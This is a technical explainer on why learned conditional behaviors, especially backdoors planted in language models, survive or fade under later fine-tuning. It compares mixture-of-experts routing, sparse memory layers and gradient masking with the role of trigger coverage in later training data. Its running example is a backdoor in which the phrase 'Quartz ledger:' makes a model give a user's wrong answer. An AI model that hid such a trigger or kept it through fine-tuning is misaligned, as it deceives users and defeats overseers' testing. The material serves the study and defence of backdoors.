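# Architectural and distributional insulation of learned behaviors from gradient updates

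## How later training changes a learned behavior

Developers rarely train a neural network only once. They first train a language model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Many models go through several rounds of fine-tuning. Each round adjusts the same parameters, or weights, that hold the results of earlier training, and only some of what the network learned before survives.

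A conditional behavior, a learned response that appears on some inputs and not others, is a special case because later training may include none of the inputs that trigger it. Such a behavior might survive because it sits in parameters that the new data do not use (architectural insulation) or because the new data do not contain the inputs that trigger it (distributional insulation).

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example of a conditional behavior. A small open language model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer in the question. In a fraction of the training examples, the experimenter puts the words "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the target to whatever answer the user suggested. After training, the model answers Lima when a user suggests Quito,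 unless the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it answers Quito. Security researchers call this a backdoor. When it works, the model follows the wrong suggestion on nearly all prompts that contain the phrase, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts stays at about 88%. Ordinary testing does not reveal the phrase, because a tester would have to guess it.

Suppose a second developer trains this model further on recipes or medical questions. The words "Quartz ledger:" never occur in the new data, so no example reinforces or corrects the behavior. Will the model still answer Quito afterwards, and if so, what kept the behavior intact?

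The phrase in this example is the trigger, meaning the inputs, or the feature they share, on which a conditional behavior appears. A trigger can also be a format, a language or a topic, and nobody needs to have planted it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that pick up conditional behaviors incidentally from their training data. A behavior fires when its parameters affect the output on the current input. It can fire without visibly changing the output. For example, the parameters behind the Quito answer may slightly shift the probabilities on a recipe without anyone noticing. How later training affects a behavior depends on whether it fires, not on whether it is visible, as the arithmetic of a single training step shows.

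### What one training step does

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next, called the target. The loss measures how poor the prediction was. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the target, so the loss is about 0.02 when that probability is 0.98 and about 3.9 when it is 0.02.

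The gradient measures how much the loss would change if each weight, on its own, rose by a tiny amount. An update then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The size of the step depends on a setting called the learning rate. Backpropagation, the procedure that calculates the gradient, starts at the output and works backwards through the layers.

For one weight in a layer the result is very simple. The weight connects an incoming activation *a*, a number that the previous layer produced, to a unit in the current layer. The unit multiplies each incoming activation by its weight and adds up the products. Let δ stand for the error signal, which is how much the loss would change if that sum rose slightly. Then

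gradient of the weight = *a* × δ

With an activation of 2 and an error signal of 0.3, the gradient is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and at a learning rate of 0.01 the weight falls by 0.006. The gradient is zero if either factor is zero. If the activation is zero, changing the weight does not change the output. If the error signal is zero, changing the weight changes the weighted sum, but a slight change in that sum does not change the loss.

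This is the mechanism behind both kinds of insulation. In practice, training adds up the gradients over many tokens, so a weight's gradient is zero only if the product is zero on every token or the contributions happen to cancel. A weight can also move when its current gradient is zero, because common optimizers carry over momentum from earlier steps and shrink all weights a little at each step (weight decay).

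### Dense layers and mixtures of experts

How often a weight has a gradient of zero depends partly on the architecture. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers combine attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token passes through the whole feed-forward network. Many activations are still zero or close to it on any given input, so not every weight gets a sizeable gradient on every token, but no component of the architecture excludes whole blocks of weights from the computation.

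A mixture of experts (MoE) does have such a component. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026) explain the design for practitioners in *Mixture-of-Experts*. An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a small trained router. For each token, the router scores every expert, picks the few with the highest scores, perhaps two of 16, and leaves the others idle. The layer's output is a weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs. Each layer routes each token separately, so two words in one sentence can take different paths, and so can the same word in different contexts. Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, which ElKady and colleagues fine-tuned, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers.

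When the router does not send a token to an expert, that expert contributes nothing to the output, so by the rule above all its weights get a gradient of exactly zero from that token. Panda, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Backpropagation Improves Training for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, treat this sparse backward update as a defect because it makes training unstable and leaves the router without signals from the experts it did not choose. Their proposed method supplies the missing signals to the router. The same property looks useful for preserving an old behavior. If the Quito answer sat in an expert that recipes never reach, training on recipes would send that expert no gradient.

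Much of an MoE model is not sparse. Every token passes through the embeddings, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, and through attention, normalization, and the router. These components make up the shared parameters, and some designs add shared experts that also run for every token.

Each expert's role emerges during training rather than being assigned by subject in advance. Developers commonly add a load-balancing term to the loss that pushes tokens towards underused experts, since otherwise the router tends to send nearly everything to a few experts. Training therefore works against an expert staying idle for an entire dataset. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) note that routers are linear maps, so tokens with similar internal representations go to similar experts. They conclude that specialization comes from the representations and not from the routing architecture. Whether recipes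 and "Quartz ledger:" go to different experts therefore depends on how the shared parameters represent them.

### Three kinds of coverage

The other source of zero gradients is the data. Coverage describes whether the later training data contain the trigger. It is absent if they don't. If they do, it is agreeing when the targets support the behavior and contrary when they oppose it.

A toy version of the Peru model shows what each kind does to a weight. One unit has an activation of 1 when the phrase is present and 0 otherwise, and a single weight connects this unit to the score for the answer "Quito". When the phrase is present, the model gives Quito a probability of 0.98. Under the usual loss, the error signal at a token's score is the probability the model gives that token, minus 1 if the token is the target.

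Contrary coverage, here prompts that contain the phrase and have Lima as their target, produces an error signal of 0.98. The activation is 1, so the gradient is also 0.98, and the updates weaken the weight that carries the behavior until the behavior is mostly gone. With agreeing coverage, the target is Quito and the error signal is only −0.02, so the weight hardly changes, and the small change strengthens the behavior. If other changes in the network had meanwhile lowered the probability of Quito to 0.6, the error signal would be −0.4 and would push the network back towards the old behavior twenty times as strongly.

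With absent coverage, the activation is 0 on every example, so the gradient of this weight is also 0, however large the errors on the recipes are. The behavior should therefore last longer than with contrary coverage, because no new example trains against it. But if training on recipes changes other weights the behavior relies on, such as those that recognize the phrase, no example in the data will repair the damage.

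A backdoor in a real network, unlike one in the toy example, usually shares units with other behaviors, so a lack of coverage in later training may not protect it. *Conditional misalignment* cites work by Lasnier and colleagues on backdoors that switch a model's output language. The attention heads that such a trigger activates overlap substantially with the heads that normally encode the output language. Later training on ordinary multilingual text would use those heads and could change them, even if the trigger never appeared.

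A model can lose factual knowledge during fine-tuning when the new data don't cover it. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tracked a language model during fine-tuning on terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of gene functions in which every term has an identifier. Before fine-tuning, the model gave the correct identifier for 43 of the terms examined. During fine-tuning, it began to give a wrong identifier for 24 of these, or 56%. Terms that were in the fine-tuning data, and so had agreeing coverage, degraded at about a tenth of the rate of terms that were left out. The sample is small, and the new data were of the same type as the facts tested, since they paired other terms with other identifiers and probably presented them in much the same way. A trigger phrase and a collection of recipes have far less in common. Still, the result shows that leaving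 an input out of the new data doesn't guarantee that the learned response to it will survive if the data contain many similar inputs.

One dataset can also combine two kinds of coverage. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a network learns an artificial grammar that builds strings of 16 symbols using nested rules. In one setting, fine-tuning then uses strings from a reduced grammar that keeps only three of every six rules. Because the network is trained to predict the next symbol, wherever it would have produced a deleted rule, the target now follows a kept one. The new data therefore provides contrary coverage of producing the deleted rules. Coverage of reading them, in a context that someone else supplies, is absent because they never occur in the new data.

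The two abilities decline at very different speeds. The network soon stops producing deleted rules, but if the experimenters supply a first half that contains some, it still completes the string in a way that fits. A large rise in the share of invalid completions comes only much later in fine-tuning. This is roughly what the toy model predicts, since a behavior is corrected quickly where the targets oppose it and drifts slowly where they don't involve it.

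The effects of contrary and absent coverage are easiest to separate when both occur in the same model. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) creates both using eight backdoors, each with a trigger of three random words and a harmless effect, such as switching to French or answering in capital letters. It removes one backdoor at a time and measures the effect on the other seven. Any such effect comes from parameters or representations they share with the removed backdoor. This spillover might help defenders remove triggers that nobody has found. It would also show that distributional insulation has limits.

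### Forgetting, and what counts as a loss

A network can lose an earlier ability when it is trained on new data that do not exercise that ability, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Kemker, McClure et al., 2017) traces the recognition of this problem to a 1989 paper by McCloskey and Cohen. The underlying difficulty is a trade-off between stability and plasticity. The more easily a network's weights change, the better it can learn new tasks, but the more this learning disrupts its earlier abilities.

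Kemker and colleagues sort the remedies into two broad approaches, which correspond closely to the two kinds of insulation. One keeps old and new representations separate, for example by reserving a path through the network for each task and then freezing it. The other, called replay, mixes old examples, or imitations of them, into the new training data. In the terms used above, replay turns absent coverage into agreeing coverage. Early proposals for the first approach included sparse representations, on the reasoning that two tasks interfere less when they activate few of the same units. However, sparsity can impair generalization and the ability to learn new tasks. When Kemker and colleagues compared five mechanisms on images and sounds, the best one varied with the type of data and the order of training, and none solved the problem. Those experiments used small classification networks,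 so they provide little evidence about the size of the effect in today's language models.

A learned behavior can remain in a model's parameters after it stops appearing in the outputs. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) lists several studies in which abilities that seemed lost after fine-tuning were still present and recoverable. It also reports its own case, in which mathematical ability returned after brief training on unrelated chat responses. Such quick recovery from unrelated material is hard to explain if the relevant weights had been overwritten. Whether a behavior still appears in the outputs is therefore a separate question from whether it remains in the parameters, and measuring only outputs can answer only the first.

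Conversely, a change in outputs can be mistaken for forgetting when it has little to do with the behavior under study. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) fine-tuned models that had learned not to follow cues in their prompts for 125 steps on harmless instruction data. Cue following rose again in all of them, and the Gemma models lost between 19% and 45% of their earlier improvement. But it also rose in the original model, which served as a control and had no such improvement to lose. Once that general increase was subtracted, the remaining increase in the Gemma models was within the variation between repeated runs.

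### Where the question came from

Much of the interest in insulated behaviors comes from a debate about what reinforcement learning produces. In reinforcement learning, a network acts, receives a reward and is updated to make rewarded actions more likely. Shard theory, proposed by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner in 2022, describes the result as a bundle of context-dependent drives, or shards. The theory started with humans. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The experience is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend, and these thoughts then influence later decisions in similar situations. GreaterWrong's *Shard Theory* entry applies the same idea to circuits in artificial networks, where reinforcement makes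 a circuit more likely to trigger again on similar inputs.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence that a trained network's drives depend on context, but less evidence that each drive has its own place in the network. The researchers studied a network that moves through mazes in search of cheese. It pursued several goals depending on context, and they could redirect it by changing a single activation. However, they found 11 separate channels that track the position of the cheese, and they describe the network's goals as redundant and distributed.

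Critics of this second point question how a local drive could survive long training, since gradient descent calculates the sensitivity of the loss to every parameter at once. If a drive contributes to a poor output, gradient descent corrects every part of it that had an influence, along with its connections to the rest of the network. Part of the answer is that, under the single-weight rule, the gradient is zero wherever one of the two factors is zero, so training leaves a drive that does not fire on the current data largely unchanged. A reinforcement learner also influences which situations it meets, and so which of its drives fire during training. The objection still applies to drives that fire often and to those that depend on parameters in constant use elsewhere.

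A conditional behavior may survive later training because its weights lie in experts that later inputs do not use. If this architectural explanation is right, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model should preserve such behaviors better than a dense one. The distributional explanation is that the behavior survives because the later data does not contain its trigger, in which case it would survive in a dense model too.

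A behavior that persists in an MoE model is consistent with both the architectural and the distributional view. The two views differ on how much sparsity adds once the later training data are fixed. If those data pair the trigger with a contrary response, sparsity may add little, because the router will tend to send the trigger to the same experts as before, and training will correct the behavior there. If the trigger is absent and a dense model loses nothing, sparsity provides no further protection. Sparsity can matter most when the trigger is absent but training on the new data still weakens the behavior by changing weights that the behavior also depends on, as probably happened to the Gene Ontology facts.

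## The case that separate parameters protect a behavior

The strongest case for architectural insulation is that the protection follows from the network's structure. If every weight that the Quito answer depends on is in an expert that recipes are never routed to, training on recipes cannot change the answer at any learning rate, even if nobody knows the behavior exists.

The idea goes back to early proposals for sparse representations. In 1991, Robert French proposed activation sharpening, which trained a network to represent each input with a few strongly active units and keep the rest largely inactive. An MoE layer gets a similar result by design, because the router leaves most of the layer inactive for each token.

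### The gradient of an idle expert

Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Mixtures of SubExperts for Large Language Continual Learning*, write a standard MoE layer as a weighted sum over the chosen experts. In slightly simplified notation, the output is

y(x) = Σ gⱼ(x) · Eⱼ(x), summed over the experts j in T(x)

Here x is the list of numbers that represents one token at this layer, and Eⱼ(x) is the output of expert j. The gate weight gⱼ(x) comes from the router's score for that expert, and T(x) is the set of k experts with the highest scores. With k = 2 and four experts whose gate weights are 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the output is 0.5 · E₁(x) + 0.3 · E₂(x).

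Now let θₑ stand for the weights inside expert e. They enter the sum only through Eₑ(x). A small change in them does not alter which experts this layer's router picks for the token, because the router reads x and never sees the expert's output. For a single token, the derivative of the output with respect to θₑ is therefore gₑ(x) · ∂Eₑ(x)/∂θₑ if e is among the chosen experts, and 0 if it is not. Multiplying by the error signal δ at the layer's output and adding up the tokens in a batch gives

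gradient of θₑ = Σ gₑ(x) · δ · ∂Eₑ(x)/∂θₑ, summed over the tokens that reach expert e

If no token reaches the expert, the sum has no terms, so the gradient is exactly zero regardless of the errors on those tokens. This happens because the layer uses only the top k experts. If it used all four experts in the example, the fourth would still receive a gradient, scaled by 0.05.

The result applies only to the expert's own weights. In many designs, the router converts its scores for all experts into gate weights that sum to 1 before it picks the top k, so an update can still change its score for an expert it didn't pick.

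The condition that no token reaches the expert is also hard to meet. If the router picked two of 16 experts at random for every token, the chance that a given expert stayed idle for 100 tokens would be about one in 600,000, and a training batch can hold more than 100,000 tokens. An expert stays idle through a whole round of fine-tuning only if the router consistently sends the new text to other experts.

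### Small gradients under Adam

Most language models train with Adam or a similar optimizer. Adam divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's own recent size, so a weight with consistently small gradients can still take steps of ordinary size. Sending very few tokens to an expert, or a very small gradient to a weight in a dense model, may therefore not be enough to protect a behavior. It often would be under plain gradient descent, where the step is proportional to the gradient.

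Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient (m) and one of its square (v). The step is

step = learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant, commonly 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. If the gradient holds steady at some positive value g, then m settles at g and √v also settles at g. The step becomes the learning rate times g / (g + ε).

| Steady gradient | Step under plain gradient descent (in learning rates) | Step under Adam (in learning rates) |
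|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.01 | 0.999999 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.000001 | 0.99 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00000001 | 0.5 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0000000001 | 0.0099 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A gradient of 10⁻⁶ is ten thousand times smaller than one of 10⁻² but moves the weight 99% as far. A small gradient gives a weight much protection only if it is near or below ε. This calculation assumes a steady gradient. If the gradient's sign varies at random from step to step, m averages towards zero while v does not, and the weight moves much less. Small gradients are therefore most harmful when the new data keep pushing a weight in the same direction.

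Rare gradients can do more damage than steady ones of the same size. If an expert has been idle for long enough, Adam's running averages m and v are both zero for its weights. When a misrouted token then reaches the expert, at common settings m rises to a tenth of the new gradient and √v to about a thirtieth of it. Each weight moves by roughly 3.2 learning rates at once and by about 32 in total before the momentum dies away, which is as far as 32 steps of ordinary training can move it. This holds for any gradient much larger than a millionth.

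AdamW, a common version of Adam, applies weight decay even to a weight whose gradient is zero, but the effect is small. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a weight decay of 0.1, a thousand steps shrink such a weight by about 0.1%, which is unlikely to matter in a short fine-tuning run.

### What the theory requires of the router

*Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proves that separate experts can limit forgetting in a simplified setting. Tasks arrive one at a time, drawn at random from a fixed pool. Each task is a linear regression with more unknowns than examples, so many solutions fit it perfectly, and training moves the model to the nearest one. The router sends each task to a single expert, leaving the others unchanged.

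With only one expert, every new task pulls the same weights towards its own solution, and the error on old tasks grows with the differences between tasks. With somewhat more experts than tasks, each expert handles a single task after an exploration period, and its weights stop changing. No new forgetting occurs from then on, so the average forgetting over all rounds shrinks. If exploration lasted 100 rounds, the average at round 1,000 would be about a tenth of what it was at round 100. With fewer experts than tasks, each expert handles a cluster of similar tasks. Some forgetting remains, and the amount depends on how much the tasks within a cluster differ. Any experts beyond those needed to cover the tasks or clusters only lengthen the exploration period.

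The result requires the router to stop learning. Its training loss combines a load-balancing term with a term that favors sending similar tasks to the same expert. If the router keeps updating under this loss, its scores for different experts eventually become so close that it sends tasks to the wrong experts, which then train on tasks they did not specialize in. The proposed algorithm therefore freezes the router once its scores have settled. In simulations with six tasks and 2,000 rounds, forgetting fell almost to zero with a frozen router and fluctuated widely without one. Experiments with neural networks on a standard set of small images showed a similar pattern.

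In the theory, each expert is a complete model and the router reads the raw input, so, unlike in an MoE language model, there are no shared layers that later training could change. The tasks also recur throughout training. During exploration, this repetition supplies examples that reinforce what was learned on old tasks, and the proof includes the resulting improvement in its result. Once the experts have settled, the guarantee no longer depends on old tasks recurring, and a task that never returned would still have its expert as long as the router stayed frozen. Full fine-tuning of an MoE language model does not meet that condition because it updates all the parameters, including the router's.

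### Assigning experts to domains

*Dynamic Expert Specialization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DES-MoE, a fine-tuning method meant to keep experts separate. The researchers use it to fine-tune DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a 26-layer MoE model, on six domains at once: mathematics, code, legal judgments, customer-service summaries, translation from Cherokee, and household commands that the model must convert into a structured format.

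The method has three components. The first is a small new router that initially imitates the original and gradually adapts to the new tasks. The second counts how often each domain uses each expert and assigns to the domain every expert used at least 60% as often as its most-used expert. On examples from that domain, a mask then sets the gradients of all other experts to zero, even those processing the current tokens. The third component is a schedule that freezes progressively more of the model. The router and the shared parameters train for the first 20% of steps, the router and the domain's experts for the next 50%, and only the domain's experts for the final 30%.

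Before fine-tuning, the model averaged 62.4 on seven general benchmarks. Full fine-tuning on the six domains lowered this average to 55.5, while DES-MoE kept it at 62.4. DES-MoE also averaged higher on the new tasks, scoring 51.6 compared with 46.6 for full fine-tuning. Going from two domains to six lowered the general score by 6.2 points under full fine-tuning and by 0.1 under DES-MoE.

The paper's main reported result is 89% less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but the paper doesn't show how this figure was calculated. The drops of 6.2 and 0.1 points imply a reduction of about 98%. The advantage over full fine-tuning is large on either figure, but the paper reports no variation between runs for these comparisons, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

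### Updating the slots that other data rarely use

A single expert is large enough to hold many unrelated behaviors. Memory layers divide a network into much smaller units. A memory layer replaces a feed-forward network with a large table of slots, each holding a trainable list of numbers. For every token, the layer looks up the few slots that best match the token's representation and combines their contents, much as an MoE layer combines the outputs of a few experts.

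In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) put one such layer, with a million slots, into a 1.3-billion-parameter language model. Each of the layer's four lookup heads picks 32 slots per token. They then taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence and tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. Its F1 score, which gives credit for partial matches with the correct answer, fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA (which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them), and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. With sparse memory fine-tuning, the model also learned the new facts at least as well as with the other two methods.

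The method updates only a small share of the slots that a batch uses, and freezes the rest of the table and the whole of the remaining model. To choose the slots, it borrows a formula from document search called TF-IDF, which gives a high score to words that are common in one document and rare in others. Here the batch takes the place of the document and the slots take the place of the words:

score of a slot = share of the batch's lookups × log(1,001 / (background batches that use the slot + 1))

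The background is a sample of 1,000 batches of ordinary pretraining text. A slot's second factor is 6.9 if it appears in none of these batches, 0.7 if it appears in 500, and 0 if it appears in all of them. In the trivia experiment, only the 500 highest-scoring slots changed at each step.

The choice of background affects what the method preserves. When Lin and colleagues used the trivia questions themselves as the background, the model forgot significantly more, because the ranking no longer steered updates away from slots that other subjects need. If a rare trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" never appears in the background text, the ranking treats the slots that serve only this phrase as unused. Those slots are safe unless the model looks them up while training on the new data, in which case they will be among the first to change.

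The choice of optimizer also affected forgetting. Lin and colleagues began with AdamW and later switched their sparse method to plain gradient descent, which reduced forgetting further. They suspected that Adam's per-weight step sizes, momentum and weight decay interact badly with sparse updates, which fits the arithmetic above. The published comparison uses the best optimizer for each method, which was plain gradient descent for the sparse method and AdamW for the other two. They report that the sparse method also caused less forgetting when all three used AdamW.

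A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), found the same broad contrast with full fine-tuning. It also tested a second way to rank slots, using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The new ranking improved retention when the new data gave only a weak training signal, but the balance between learning and forgetting varied with the task.

### Blocking updates while a behavior fires

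An idle expert is protected only while nothing activates it. Gradient masking, which blocks chosen data from updating chosen parameters, can protect weights even while they are in use. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues describe a general form of it in *Gradient Routing* (2024).

In gradient routing, the developer first decides which region of the network should learn from which data. During training, every example passes forward through the network as usual, and all regions can contribute to the output. During backpropagation, gradient routing multiplies the error signal passed from one unit to the previous one by a number that depends on the example, where 1 lets the signal through and 0 stops it. The optimizer then updates the weights with the remaining gradients. After training, the developer can keep the region or delete it to remove what it has learned.

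In a small demonstration, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructed the images. Masks let digits 0 to 4 train only the first 16 numbers and digits 5 to 9 only the other 16, and a penalty kept the numbers small. A second decoder was then trained to reconstruct all ten digits from the second half alone. It could reproduce 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4, because the masks had kept almost all information about those digits out of that half.

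The masks can work even if the developer labels only some of the relevant data. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model on children's stories and routed words from stories about forests and trees to a set of extra neurons, which they later deleted. When only some of these stories were labeled, this method reduced the model's ability to predict forest stories more than leaving the labeled ones out of training did, but it also did more damage to the model's predictions of other stories. The proposed explanation, called absorption, is that once the extra neurons contain features useful for forest stories, the model also uses them on unlabeled forest stories. This reduces its prediction errors, which weakens the error signals that would have taught the same features to other parts of the network.

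The same paper also combines masks with a mixture of experts. An agent moved around a small grid containing two kinds of target, one desired and one not. When a label showed which target the agent had reached, a mask limited the update to the expert assigned to that target. When there was no label, both experts trained normally. With labels available 5% of the time, the expert for the desired target performed about as well as competing methods that had labels six times as often. The masks determined what each expert learned, and having separate experts made the masks easier to apply.

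Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, change the point at which the mask applies. Stopping the error signal at a unit protects the weights that lead into the unit but not those that lead out of it. An outgoing weight's gradient is the unit's activation times the error signal at the next layer, and neither factor passes through the blocked point. Their version, selective gradient masking, calculates all gradients normally and then sets those of the protected weights to zero just before the update. It treats the training data in three ways:

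| Training data | What happens | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as belonging to the target subject | Gradients of the general weights become zero | Only the weights set aside for the subject |
| Labeled as other material | The weights set aside for the subject count as zero during the forward pass | Only the general weights |
| Unlabeled | Normal training | Both |

Shilov and colleagues trained a dense transformer with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward units in each block for Spanish. They deliberately left 144 million tokens of Spanish, a fifth of the total, unlabeled. After they deleted the Spanish weights, the rest of the network predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. This leakage was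 lower in larger models, but the largest in that comparison was still tiny by current standards.

In a second experiment, a 254-million-parameter model was trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the target subject. After deletion, it needed 350 steps of further training to relearn biology to the level of an ordinary model, compared with 50 steps for a model treated with a conventional unlearning method. The slow relearning suggests that the general weights had not kept most of the biology. The method slowed the learning of everything else by about 5%.

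However, a behavior can change even when a mask keeps its weights fixed. Suppose a protected expert raises the score for "Quito" by 4 whenever "Quartz ledger:" is present, and the new data contain the phrase with Lima as the target. Training can still change the unprotected weights so that they lower the same score by 6. The model then answers Lima even though the expert still raises Quito's score. Further training that disturbed those weights could bring the Quito answer back.

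### The architecture and the rule

Most of these experiments combine separate parameters with a rule about which parameters may change. Critics of the architectural explanation can argue that the rule protects the behavior and that the separate parameters only make the rule easy to apply. Several of the experiments include comparisons that bear on this objection.

Full fine-tuning in the DES-MoE experiments used the same mixture of experts and still lowered the general benchmark score by almost seven points. Li, Wang and colleagues also ran their method without the component that assigns experts to domains and masks the rest. The general score fell to 55.6, almost the same as under full fine-tuning. The overlap between the experts used for law and for code rose from 0.18 to 0.47, so the component seems to have helped keep them separate. Because the test removed assignment and masking together,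 it cannot distinguish their effects, but it shows that having experts and a router was not enough to preserve the general score.

Memory layers provide similar evidence. When Lin and colleagues updated every slot that a batch used, the model learned about as much as before but forgot more. Slots that the batch did not look up had zero gradient in both cases, so the extra forgetting came from slots that old and new inputs share. Full fine-tuning of the same memory model caused far more forgetting still. Kang and colleagues write that MoE models lose earlier abilities unless something prevents their experts from overlapping or drifting. Liu, Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *CP-MoE*, add that load balancing can send unrelated inputs to a specialized expert just to even out usage across experts. Both groups propose remedies, so they have some interest in describing the problem as serious.

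Selective gradient masking provides the clearest evidence that the rule can work without a sparse architecture. It confined most of what a dense transformer learned about Spanish to a small set of ordinary weights, without a learned router.

Freezing the old weights does not guarantee protection. LoRA leaves every original weight untouched, yet performance on NaturalQuestions fell by 71%. The added matrices act on every input, so they can disturb an old answer without changing the weights that produced it. An old behavior survives only if its own weights stay the same and the changed weights have little effect on the prompts that trigger it. Freezing meets the first condition. Separate parameters can help with both, because an expert or slot that changes during training on recipes does not affect prompts that never reach it.

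The results therefore test different things:

| Result | How the parameters are separate | What else limits updates | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Lin and colleagues | One expert per task or cluster of tasks | The router freezes after exploration | The architecture, given a fixed router |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | Experts in a language model | A mask for each domain and a freezing schedule | The rule, applied to experts |
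| Lin and colleagues | A million memory slots | Only the top-ranked slots change | The rule, with help from the fine division into slots |
| Cloud and colleagues | A region that the developer chooses | Masks on the error signal | The rule |
| Shilov and colleagues | Chosen heads and units in a dense model | Masks on the weights' gradients | The rule |

The only result that mainly tests the architecture comes from a simplified model without shared layers. All five studies measure broad abilities, such as answering factual questions or predicting Spanish text, rather than planting a conditional behavior and checking whether it survives later training without its trigger. Many inputs exercise these broad abilities, which probably depend on more of the network than a response to a single trigger phrase does.

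Ordinary fine-tuning applies none of these rules and leaves every weight trainable, including the router's. A behavior like the Quito answer then has only the protection shown in the derivation, which is that its expert's gradient is exactly zero as long as no new token reaches that expert.

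## The case that the later training data decide

Whether an expert stays idle and receives zero gradient depends on the new data as much as on the expert. Data that contain "Quartz ledger:" would probably reach the experts that produce the Quito answer. According to the distributional explanation, the later training data therefore determine whether training can correct a behavior, and the architecture affects only how much unrelated data disturb it. A short formula for how a training step on one input changes the output on another supports most of this claim.

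### The effect of one input on another

Take a single number that the model outputs, such as its score for "Quito", and write it as f(x) for an input x. Every weight has some influence on this number, meaning the rate at which f(x) would rise if that weight alone rose slightly. The list of all these influences is the output gradient, ∇f(x). Let L′(x) stand for the loss derivative, the rate at which the loss on x would rise if f(x) itself rose slightly. It is negative when the output is too low and positive when it is too high. The output gradient times L′(x) is the gradient of the loss, so a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η gives

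change in the weights = −η · L′(x) · ∇f(x)

Now let x* be an input that contains the trigger. If the step is small, each weight changes f(x*) by its own change times its influence on f(x*). Adding up these contributions gives

change in f(x*) ≈ −η · L′(x) · ⟨∇f(x*), ∇f(x)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Suppose a model has only two weights, whose influences on the output are 3 and 0 for a recipe and 2 and 5 for the trigger input. The inner product is 2 × 3 + 5 × 0 = 6. The second weight has more influence on the trigger output, but it adds nothing here because its influence on the recipe output is 0. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a loss derivative of −0.5, a step on the recipe changes only the first weight and raises the trigger output by 0.03.

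Researchers call this inner product the neural tangent kernel. It measures how similar two inputs are for a given network at a given point in training. *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (He and Su, 2019) used it to group similar images, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (Lan, Vasan and Mahmood, 2025) used it to analyze forgetting.

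A language model outputs a probability for every possible token instead of a single number. Ren (2025), in the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the formula for this case. The loss derivative becomes a list of error signals, one for each token's score, and the inner product becomes a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. A third factor accounts for probabilities having to sum to 1, so that raising one lowers others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of models that refuse harmless requests, applies this formula to the first token of a response because the rest of the response depends heavily on it.

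The formula leaves out terms proportional to the square of the learning rate. Ren argues that these terms matter little over one or a few small steps, though they can matter over a long run. The formula also assumes that the step does not change which experts the router picks. If the step does change them, the output can change abruptly.

### Shared and expert terms

Because the inner product is a sum over weights, one can split it into groups of weights. *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) calculates it this way, one block of parameters at a time. For a model with a single MoE layer, the split is

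⟨∇f(x*), ∇f(x)⟩ = S(x*, x) + Σ gₑ(x*) · gₑ(x) · Kₑ(x*, x), summed over the experts e that both inputs use

S(x*, x) is the part of the sum from the shared parameters, including the router. The gate weight of expert e is gₑ, as before, and Kₑ is the inner product for that expert's own output on the two inputs. An expert that only one input uses drops out because it doesn't affect the other output. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) derives the same kind of sum over experts for a model in which the router is frozen and only the experts can learn, so there is no shared term.

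The gate weights determine how much an overlap matters. Suppose the trigger input gives expert A a weight of 0.7 and expert B a weight of 0.3, while a recipe gives 0.7 to expert C and 0.3 to B. If every Kₑ equals 1, the expert part of the sum is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. For the trigger input paired with itself, it is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, so sharing only the minor expert produces about 16% of the full effect. Sharing only the main expert would produce about 84%. Some overlap is likely because a prompt contains many tokens, and an expert enters the sum if at least one token from each prompt reaches it.

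*FLAME* (2026) describes a system for learning a series of tasks with text, images and other kinds of data. Each kind of data has its own router, but all the routers choose from the same pool of experts. Tasks that share no kind of data can interfere only through experts that both tasks' routers select. However, a penalty pushes each router to use the whole pool, so some overlap will probably remain.

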